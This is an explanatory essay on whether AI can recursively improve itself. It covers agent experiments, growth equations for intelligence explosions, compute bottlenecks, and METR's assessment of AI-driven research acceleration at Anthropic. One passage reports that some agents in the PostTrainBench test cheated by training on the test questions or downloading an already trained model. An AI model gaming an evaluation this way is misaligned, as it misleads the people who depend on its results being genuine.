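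Shi and colleagues consider this change of plan more important than the final score, because the system had detected that its own measure was misleading. That description is fair, but the fixed rules already required the planning agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them. The system also had access to the leaderboard after every round, so part of the last small gain may be specific to that test. The experiment was a single campaign on one model and one contest. The system has since trained models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but there were no human entries of that size for comparison.

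Agents given less help have done less well. In *PostTrainBench*, a test from early 2026, agents had ten hours and one powerful chip to post-train small models without starting code. The best agent's models averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers had released. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading an already trained model. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that trained Gemma, a small Google model, to answer difficult science questions. Its first attempt scored zero because of a problem with the answer format. The agent found the cause, changed the training and reached 30.1%. Guessing among the four answer choices would score 25%, so the agent had mostly taught the model to answer in the right format.

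### How far the gains carried over

These experiments differ most in whether they changed the part that finds improvements.

| System | Did it improve its way of finding improvements? | Where else did the gains help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friedberg's machine | No | Nowhere that he showed |
| EURISKO | Slightly, through rules about writing rules | General rules for fleets survived a change in the game |
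| Self-Taught Optimizer | Yes, with a strong enough language model | Five new kinds of task |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Probably | Other language models and programming languages |
| AlphaEvolve | Hardly; it saved some training time for its successor | Google's own chips and data centres |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | No | A larger model of the same design |
| A-Evolve-Training | It revised its search plan, but nobody ran it with the old plan for comparison | Not tested on other puzzles or models |

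Improvements to tools and methods have carried over best. A better way to edit files is useful for almost any program, while putting 101 people on a spaceship helps only under one set of rules.

None of the recent systems trained the model it ran on. Better code around a fixed model can improve results, but only up to a point, much as Yudkowsky's compiler eventually ran out of speed-ups. AlphaEvolve came closest to getting past this limit, and it cut training time by 1%. The agents that tuned training changed the weights of a different model, which then took no part in the research. Combining the two kinds of experiment would mean training a model to be a better AI researcher, using it to train the next one, and measuring whether the second gain was larger or smaller than the first.

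### Bentley's objection

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) described A-Evolve-Training's gains as modest. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that such experiments lead anywhere near runaway improvement. In the article, he called it "nonsense" to think that an AI will "magically" start producing better and better AIs by itself, and pointed out that computer systems have improved themselves in response to feedback for decades. He thinks real recursive self-improvement would require an AI to improve its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world.

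He is right that a loop of trying changes, testing them and keeping the ones that work is old and proves little. Friedberg had one in 1957. But the suggested changes have become much better since then. Friedberg's machine guessed, and Lenat had to remove EURISKO's bad ideas every morning. An agent based on a language model can read an error message, work out what went wrong and write a sensible correction. A better model can also make the same loop succeed where it had failed, as happened when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 in STOP. So the failure of older systems is weak evidence about what the next one will do.

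AI systems have also begun to meet two of Bentley's requirements in part. A-Evolve-Training improved a model's training, and AlphaEvolve improved a chip's circuits. His demand for exhaustive testing is too strict, since human developers don't test their models exhaustively either. They only have to choose the better version more often than not. Even this can be difficult. In one round of A-Evolve-Training, the internal score rose by nine points but the leaderboard score rose by only one.

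AI can speed up research long before it fully meets Bentley's requirements or El Louadi's demand for a system free of human direction. Researchers in China have proposed reaching self-improving AI in stages. Kayla Blomquist, a researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the proposal describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

Bentley's doubt about "better and better" is harder to answer. Most of these experiments lasted days or weeks and used the same model to do the research throughout, so they could not show whether gains would continue from one generation to the next. The researchers in China also acknowledged that self-improvement would be pointless if developing and testing each new model took more resources than the model was worth.

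## Equations for growth that feeds on itself

Whether gains continue from one generation of AI to the next depends on how much each improvement speeds up the search for more. Researchers often study this with one short equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is an AI's capability, by whatever measure the researcher chooses, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, determines how strongly current capability raises the rate of improvement. When capability doubles, that rate rises 41% if r is 0.5, doubles if r is 1, and nearly triples if r is 1.5.

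Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. Small differences in r soon produce very different results:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 1.99 years | 3.98 | 7.32 | 40,000 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With r at 0.5, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 50% a year after two years. With r at 1, A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. With r at 1.5, the growth rate keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at exactly two years, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

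Researchers can use a model that has a singularity without expecting anything real to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, is not sure that anyone in the field does expect this. He compares such models to exponential growth, which often fits the start of a process well but stops fitting as the process nears some limit. The equation with r at 1.5 might describe AI accurately until A reached 400, a 400-fold rise, and then fail five weeks before the supposed singularity.

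Some measures can reach infinity even when nothing extraordinary has happened. One example is the average number of tasks a program completes between mistakes. A program that fails once in a hundred tasks scores 100, and one that never fails scores infinity. Ord thinks the same could happen with "time horizons", a popular measure based on the length of the tasks an AI can complete. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of task, but it might still be poor at learning or inventing things.

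### Earlier formulas

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given effort. Suppose the AI does nearly all the work, so effort is proportional to A. If recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves whenever A doubles, r is 2 and there is a singularity. If recalcitrance doubles whenever A doubles, r is 0 and A rises in a straight line. The formula is hard to dispute because recalcitrance can take whatever value fits the facts, so it can be used to forecast growth only if somebody measures recalcitrance separately.

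Yudkowsky had asked for such measurements in 2013. To show how much depended on them, he described three possible worlds, an intelligence "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion". In the fizzle, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work an AI puts into improving itself. At first, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of about 6.908 units of performance. Adding that gain to the next round's work raises the figure to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. The combustion is roughly the gradual speed-up Hanson expected, and the explosion is Yudkowsky's "foom".

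Yudkowsky presented the returns as an open problem and did not estimate them. Later researchers studied them with a model that economists already used for ordinary research.

### Deriving r from a model of research

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The other two symbols stand for obstacles researchers face.

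The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at once usually produce less than twice as much, because some of them try the same ideas and all of them have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its progress.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5 and technology has improved fourfold, the same team improves it at half the original percentage rate. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. Jones explained that real economies had grown steadily because the number of researchers had kept rising.

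AI changes this because software can be the researcher as well as the product. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of each chip, and suppose that AI already does research as well as people. A company with a fixed amount of compute, C, can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to C × A. Ord puts L = CA into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

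With compute fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, who do 41% more useful research after allowing for duplication. The next percentage gain is 32% harder to find, but the extra research more than makes up for this, so the growth rate rises by about 7%. If β is 0.6 instead, the next gain is 52% harder to find, and the growth rate falls by about 7%.

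Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use its AI researchers to make a more intelligent system whenever that was the better choice. But it is a lower bound only if AI can do every part of the research and the fixed supply of compute doesn't hold the work back, and both assumptions are disputed.

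### Estimates for software

Researchers have mostly estimated the ratio λ/β rather than r itself, and many of them also call the ratio r. This is confusing, but it matters little when the only question is whether growth accelerates, because the ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point.

The ratio is easier to estimate because, when progress and research effort both grow steadily, it equals the growth rate of progress divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubles every two years, the ratio is 1 when software efficiency also doubles every two years, and 2 when software efficiency doubles every year.

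Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied several statistical methods to past software research. For chess they used Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have updated since 2013, and measured how much less computing it needed over time to play equally well. Their estimate for chess was just below 1. For other kinds of software they reported ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value:

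| Software | Estimate of λ/β |
| --- | --- |
| Chess (Stockfish) | About 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and SAT solvers are not the kind of AI system that could take over research.

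The ranges are wide partly because nobody is sure what to count as research effort. For chess, it could be the few people working on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the smaller group usually grows faster, so using it as the measure makes each bit of effort look less productive. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its programmers added a neural network. That idea came from outside the project, so the project's own effort doesn't fully explain the gain. Erdil and colleagues found that, in practice, there may be no measure of effort that fits the data much better than assuming effort makes no difference.

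Other models have still had to rely on these numbers. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a default ratio of λ to β of 1.25 for software, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which makes r 1.08. With k at 1 per year and A starting at 1, a singularity would take 12.5 years, compared with two years when r is 1.5. Raising β from 0.1 to 1, with λ unchanged, would lower r from 1.3 to 0.4.

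In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a similar model to estimate how much progress fully automated research could bring if compute stayed fixed. They considered ratios from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and assumed that the ratio would fall as software approached its limits. They put the chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60%, and of at least ten years' worth at about 20%. Davidson and Daniel Eth had also concluded that year that the ratio was more likely than not above 1.

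Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill were more sceptical of the data. In their essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models and found ranges on both sides of 1. They thought the results made an explosion hard to rule out, but the measures of effort and progress were very imperfect. A middle value of 1.2 is therefore a weak reason to expect acceleration. It comes from periods when people did the research, compute was growing as fast as the staff, and nobody recorded how much each contributed.

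### The time each round takes

In the equation, improvement is continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce another. Real gains come in rounds, because a company has to train and test a model before using it for research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that unless it shrinks towards zero, a singularity is impossible, however large the gains are.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and that each round lasts six months and adds A² to A. The equivalent continuous equation has r = 2 and reaches infinity after six months. With separate rounds, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after three years, about 10 trillion. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, but A never becomes infinite, because it is finite after every round and only finitely many rounds fit into any length of time.

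Suppose each round doubles A. If every round takes six months, growth is exponential, and A is 1,024 times its starting value after five years. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds end after 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings before the year is over. The tenth doubling comes about nine hours before the end of the year, and the twentieth about half a minute before.

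This result requires only that the gains add up without limit within a finite time, so the doublings are not essential. If each round added only 1 to A, infinitely many rounds in a year would still take A to infinity.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 argument about computers that design faster computers relied on shrinking rounds like these. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later worked out how fast the rounds would have to shrink for their total time to stay finite. Suppose the first round takes a year. If the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the later rounds instead take a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, all the rounds together take less than 20 months.

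Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows how much the generation time can matter even when no singularity is possible. In Chicago in 1942, the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of them were released late. Without that delay, the same multiplication per generation would have doubled the number every tenth of a second.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI companies could bring the generation time close to zero. An agent can rewrite the code around a language model in seconds, but the gains would probably soon run out. Better training methods take months to develop and use. Developing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these processes, but some minimum time would probably remain.

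Suppose no round can take less than a month. The first three doublings then take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. Growth accelerates for most of the first year and then becomes exponential. After two years, A is about 65,000 times its starting value, compared with 16 times if each round had continued to take six months. If an explosion happens, Ord expects it to follow roughly this course. Progress would go from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, continue at that pace for a while, and level off as it met some other limit.

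His result also affects how to interpret early signs of an explosion. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard equation would conclude that r was above 1 and a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Since returns can change later, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

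Singularities aside, the difference between these kinds of growth may matter less than it seems, because people would have little time to respond to a 65,000-fold rise in two years, whatever happened afterwards. The more urgent question is whether growth would accelerate at all.

### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

The derivation of r holds compute fixed and assumes that more AI researchers always help. But AI researchers need compute for their experiments as well as for their thinking. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting.

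They could also choose their experiments better and run small tests instead of large ones. How far this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily research effort can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what an explosion would require in each case, with compute fixed:

- If σ is above 1, effort can make up for a shortage of compute, and an explosion needs only λ greater than β, as before.
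- If σ is exactly 1, the shortage weakens the loop. With compute and effort equally important, λ has to be more than twice β, so a ratio of 1.25 would not be enough.
- If σ is below 1, there is a maximum rate of research that no number of AI researchers can exceed. An explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

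To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the companies could easily replace staff with compute, they should have shifted their spending heavily towards compute, and they seem to have done so. The estimate for σ was 2.58, well above 1.

But the size of a useful experiment has also changed. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the relevant price is that of one such test, which rose faster than salaries because the best models grew faster than compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate for σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without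 extra experiments.

So the same data support opposite answers, depending on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The data are also limited to 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. It was later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

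Compute for training could be a bottleneck too. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in 2025 suggested that many improvements in training methods help large models much more than small ones. If so, an AI might discover excellent methods that bring little benefit until the company has enough chips to use them at a larger scale. But researchers may have found these methods because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for others.

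*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers another bottleneck, the work that only people can do. If people have to do a tenth of the tasks in AI research, one after another, and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times as fast as before, however efficient the AI becomes. But if a better AI can also do half of the remaining human tasks, the limit rises to twenty times. Making AI cheaper to run is therefore different from making it able to do new kinds of work, and a model that includes only the first will make the human bottleneck look permanent. The paper's model leaves out bottlenecks in compute for experiments and training, so it doesn't settle that dispute.

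### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for a condition that researchers could check without knowing the exact shape of all these relationships. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress in AI keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In their basic model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

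- the return to research, or how much faster training methods improve when research effort grows faster
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much better training methods add to AI capability.

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They are multiplied because a gain must pass through all three stages to complete the loop. If better methods increase capability by 2%, but each 1% increase in capability adds only 0.1% to research effort, most of the gain is lost before the next round starts. The return to research corresponds to λ/β in Jones's model. The other two numbers replace the assumption that doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the amount of research.

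Cunningham and colleagues took their approximate values from published data. They assumed that training methods had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort had also tripled, which makes the return to research 1. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Their condition requires each additional point on that index to increase research effort by about 15%.

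They then compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that figure is accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To meet the condition over the whole period, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

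Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research effort also rises by less than engineers' speed does, because research needs compute as well as labour. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones.

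The conclusion also depends heavily on the return to research. One estimate they mention, by Anson Ho, is that AI methods have become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With only that figure changed, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% a point, and 9% is enough to pass it. The available data therefore can't reliably show which side of the threshold the loop is on. Nor does this result show that an acceleration has begun, since the estimates cover different periods and research effort has probably been growing faster too. In a note about the work, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and employs two of the researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

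An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI is good at improving and half from one it can't improve. Even if AI eliminates the first half, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely. They also think AI could improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of AI research, but slowly at other work.

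Slower loops also operate outside the laboratory. A company with better AI can earn or raise more money, then buy more chips and data to build a still better system. This could sustain progress after a shortage of compute had begun to limit software improvements, though building data centres takes much longer than changing a program.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not come close to justifying such an extraordinary claim. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest part, and that chips will reach physical limits. He also argues that ability tends to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, steady improvements have required exponentially more computing power.

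The growth models already include the first of these points as β, and r can be above 1 even when ideas get harder to find. In computer chips, for example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the usual rate of progress took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort had therefore doubled just over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about 21 times, or around five times for each doubling of effort. But the chip industry also needed increasingly expensive factories, which an AI could not provide by thinking harder. Chess software, with a ratio below 1, supports Thorstad's side. Returns diminish in both cases, and only measurement can show whether they diminish severely enough to stop an acceleration.

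The argument from chess depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis does. Chess programs' ratings have risen fairly steadily, but the rating scale is logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, the programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale measures how much faster a better AI would do AI research, which the loop depends on.

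Thorstad's point about the slowest part of a process has held up better. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate supports it, and no one has yet shown that AI researchers could make rapid progress for long with a fixed supply of compute. He is also right that physical limits would eventually end any explosion, but we don't know how far it would go first. Ord lists several limits that could apply much earlier than the laws of physics, including the maximum performance of silicon chips or neural networks and a lack of training data about parts of the world that nobody has written about.

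Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is far more intelligent than people. Someone could agree with him and still expect AI research to go much faster. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, each year would bring a decade's worth of new AI capabilities, whatever the value of r.

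## How much AI speeds up its own development

The equations for self-improvement depend on numbers that only AI companies have, such as how fast their training methods improve and how much of the research AI does. In 2026 Anthropic published some of its own figures and let the nonprofit METR examine many more. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

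### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In June, Favaro and Clark reported Anthropic's own figures in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

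Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a program twice as long may be no more useful. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up half the day, even an AI that wrote the code instantly would only double the engineer's output. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. A separate Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes.

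Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to this for four years, so the fixes did not speed up the development of its next model by four years.

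Anthropic tests every new model on the same research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison between models is fair because they all start with the same code, but Favaro and Clark warn that the figure of 52 depends on how much that code can be improved. Companies have already tuned the code that trains their largest models. When AlphaEvolve sped up one part of Gemini's training code, for example, total training time fell by only 1%.

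Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak model's own performance, and the best was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

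Favaro and Clark think AI models are still weak at judging what is worth doing. To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

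These were moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 others, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which of their choices will turn out badly, so they can't take Claude's advice only in those cases. On this test, the models' judgement did improve over a few months, at least as another Claude model assessed it.

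### Polls and timed trials

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown how badly people can judge such gains.

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a 2025 trial in which METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly decided which ones the programmer could use AI for. Most chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

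Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence of how AI affects programmers now. But the trial showed that experienced programmers could be wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

As programmers came to rely more on AI, METR found it harder to run such a trial with a fair comparison group. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that its second study was missing many of the tasks programmers expected AI to help with most, and probably many of the keenest AI users. Participants had to agree to do some tasks without AI, and METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150. METR therefore considered its new estimate of the speedup a likely lower bound.

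Anthropic's surveys have the opposite problem, because they include the keenest users but rely on their opinions. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had cited in its February report on the risks of its models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all the research itself.

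The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called them very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because one person's productivity gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

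Even if every answer was accurate, the company's progress would have sped up by much less than fourfold. In Jones's model of research, with λ at 0.5, four times as much research effort only doubles the rate of progress, and twelve times as much raises it about 3.5 times. A shortage of compute for experiments would reduce both figures. The poll's fourfold figure is therefore compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace or a much smaller change.

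### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

To get beyond self-reports and look at the models themselves, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and received data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the efficiency of training methods. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free for the work.

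METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

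The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats each AI model as having a capability, C, and each test as having a difficulty, D. It assumes that the model's score on a test follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided that enough other models link the tests together. For scale, Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best model's score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

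METR plotted the capability of each Anthropic model against time and found that the line became 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, raised the estimate. Anthropic had earlier calculated about 1.7, without the newest models, for the technical description of Claude Haiku 5.5.

Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave different answers:

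| Estimate | How many times as fast |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's figure without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 |
| METR's calculation with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| The range of METR's alternative calculations | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement, using the unpublished evidence too | About 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

### How the index could mislead

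METR gets the estimate of 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. It offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration was only catching up. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did, in which case the comparison understates its progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it after examining the question with public data.

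Ord raised another objection, which 80,000 Hours considered the strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and each big increase in training size tends to bring a single jump in ability. If that jump is treated separately, the index rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index was just the part of the analysis Anthropic allowed it to publish. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss METR's judgement, but it doesn't answer Ord's point about the index, and outsiders can't assess that other evidence.

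The index also becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and *a* = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and models at 160, 170 and 180 score 73%, 88% and 95%. The first ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 23 percentage points to the score, but the last adds only seven. Close to the top, a few questions with wrong answers in the key can hide a real difference between two models or create a false one. METR noted that models were getting close to full marks on more and more of Anthropic's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled a later METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

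A point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests, so twice as many points a year doesn't mean twice as much useful work. The tests also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming problems. Companies find it easiest to train models on the same kinds of task, so the index may overstate how fast the models are improving at everything else.

It could also understate progress. 80,000 Hours cites METR's example of mathematics, where test scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Once a model can answer nearly every question on a test, the test can't show how much more the model can do.

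### Whether AI caused the acceleration

An AI company can make better models by using more compute, and Anthropic's compute has been growing. METR was confident that this growth did not explain why progress sped up, because training compute had not begun to grow faster than before, and steady growth in compute could account only for steady progress.

Ruling out compute doesn't show that AI was the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this guess implies that without AI's help it would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI's contribution would be about a quarter of the old pace if the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, and 1.6 times the old pace if it has tripled.

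One reason to credit AI for the acceleration is that it began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But METR thought other causes had probably also played a large part at first. According to 80,000 Hours, extra staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

METR's interviews suggest how AI could have kept it going. One researcher said that Anthropic had found very promising directions only because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". An idea that once went untested because it would have taken a week might now take an afternoon to test. An assistant with limited judgement could plausibly speed up research this way, if there is enough compute for the extra experiments.

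AI still mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". According to Anthropic figures reported by 80,000 Hours, Claude carried out almost none of the company's research from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. The two findings are compatible if that quarter consists mostly of less important projects.

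In June Anthropic said people were still better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. One employee called this "seeing the bigger picture". Favaro and Clark argue that AI can speed up research a great deal without such judgement, because major new ideas come years apart and most progress in between comes from making a system larger, finding what goes wrong and fixing it. They add that AI may later acquire this judgement too, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

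The test on researchers' wrong turns gives that last suggestion some support, but only for small decisions within a project. If AI does not learn to choose projects well, people's decisions could become the slowest part of the work, as code review already has. Anthropic's staff were producing far more ideas with Claude's help than the company could pursue.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the work down, and forecasts for future models. METR had the right to disclose how much its findings depended on this material, and concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

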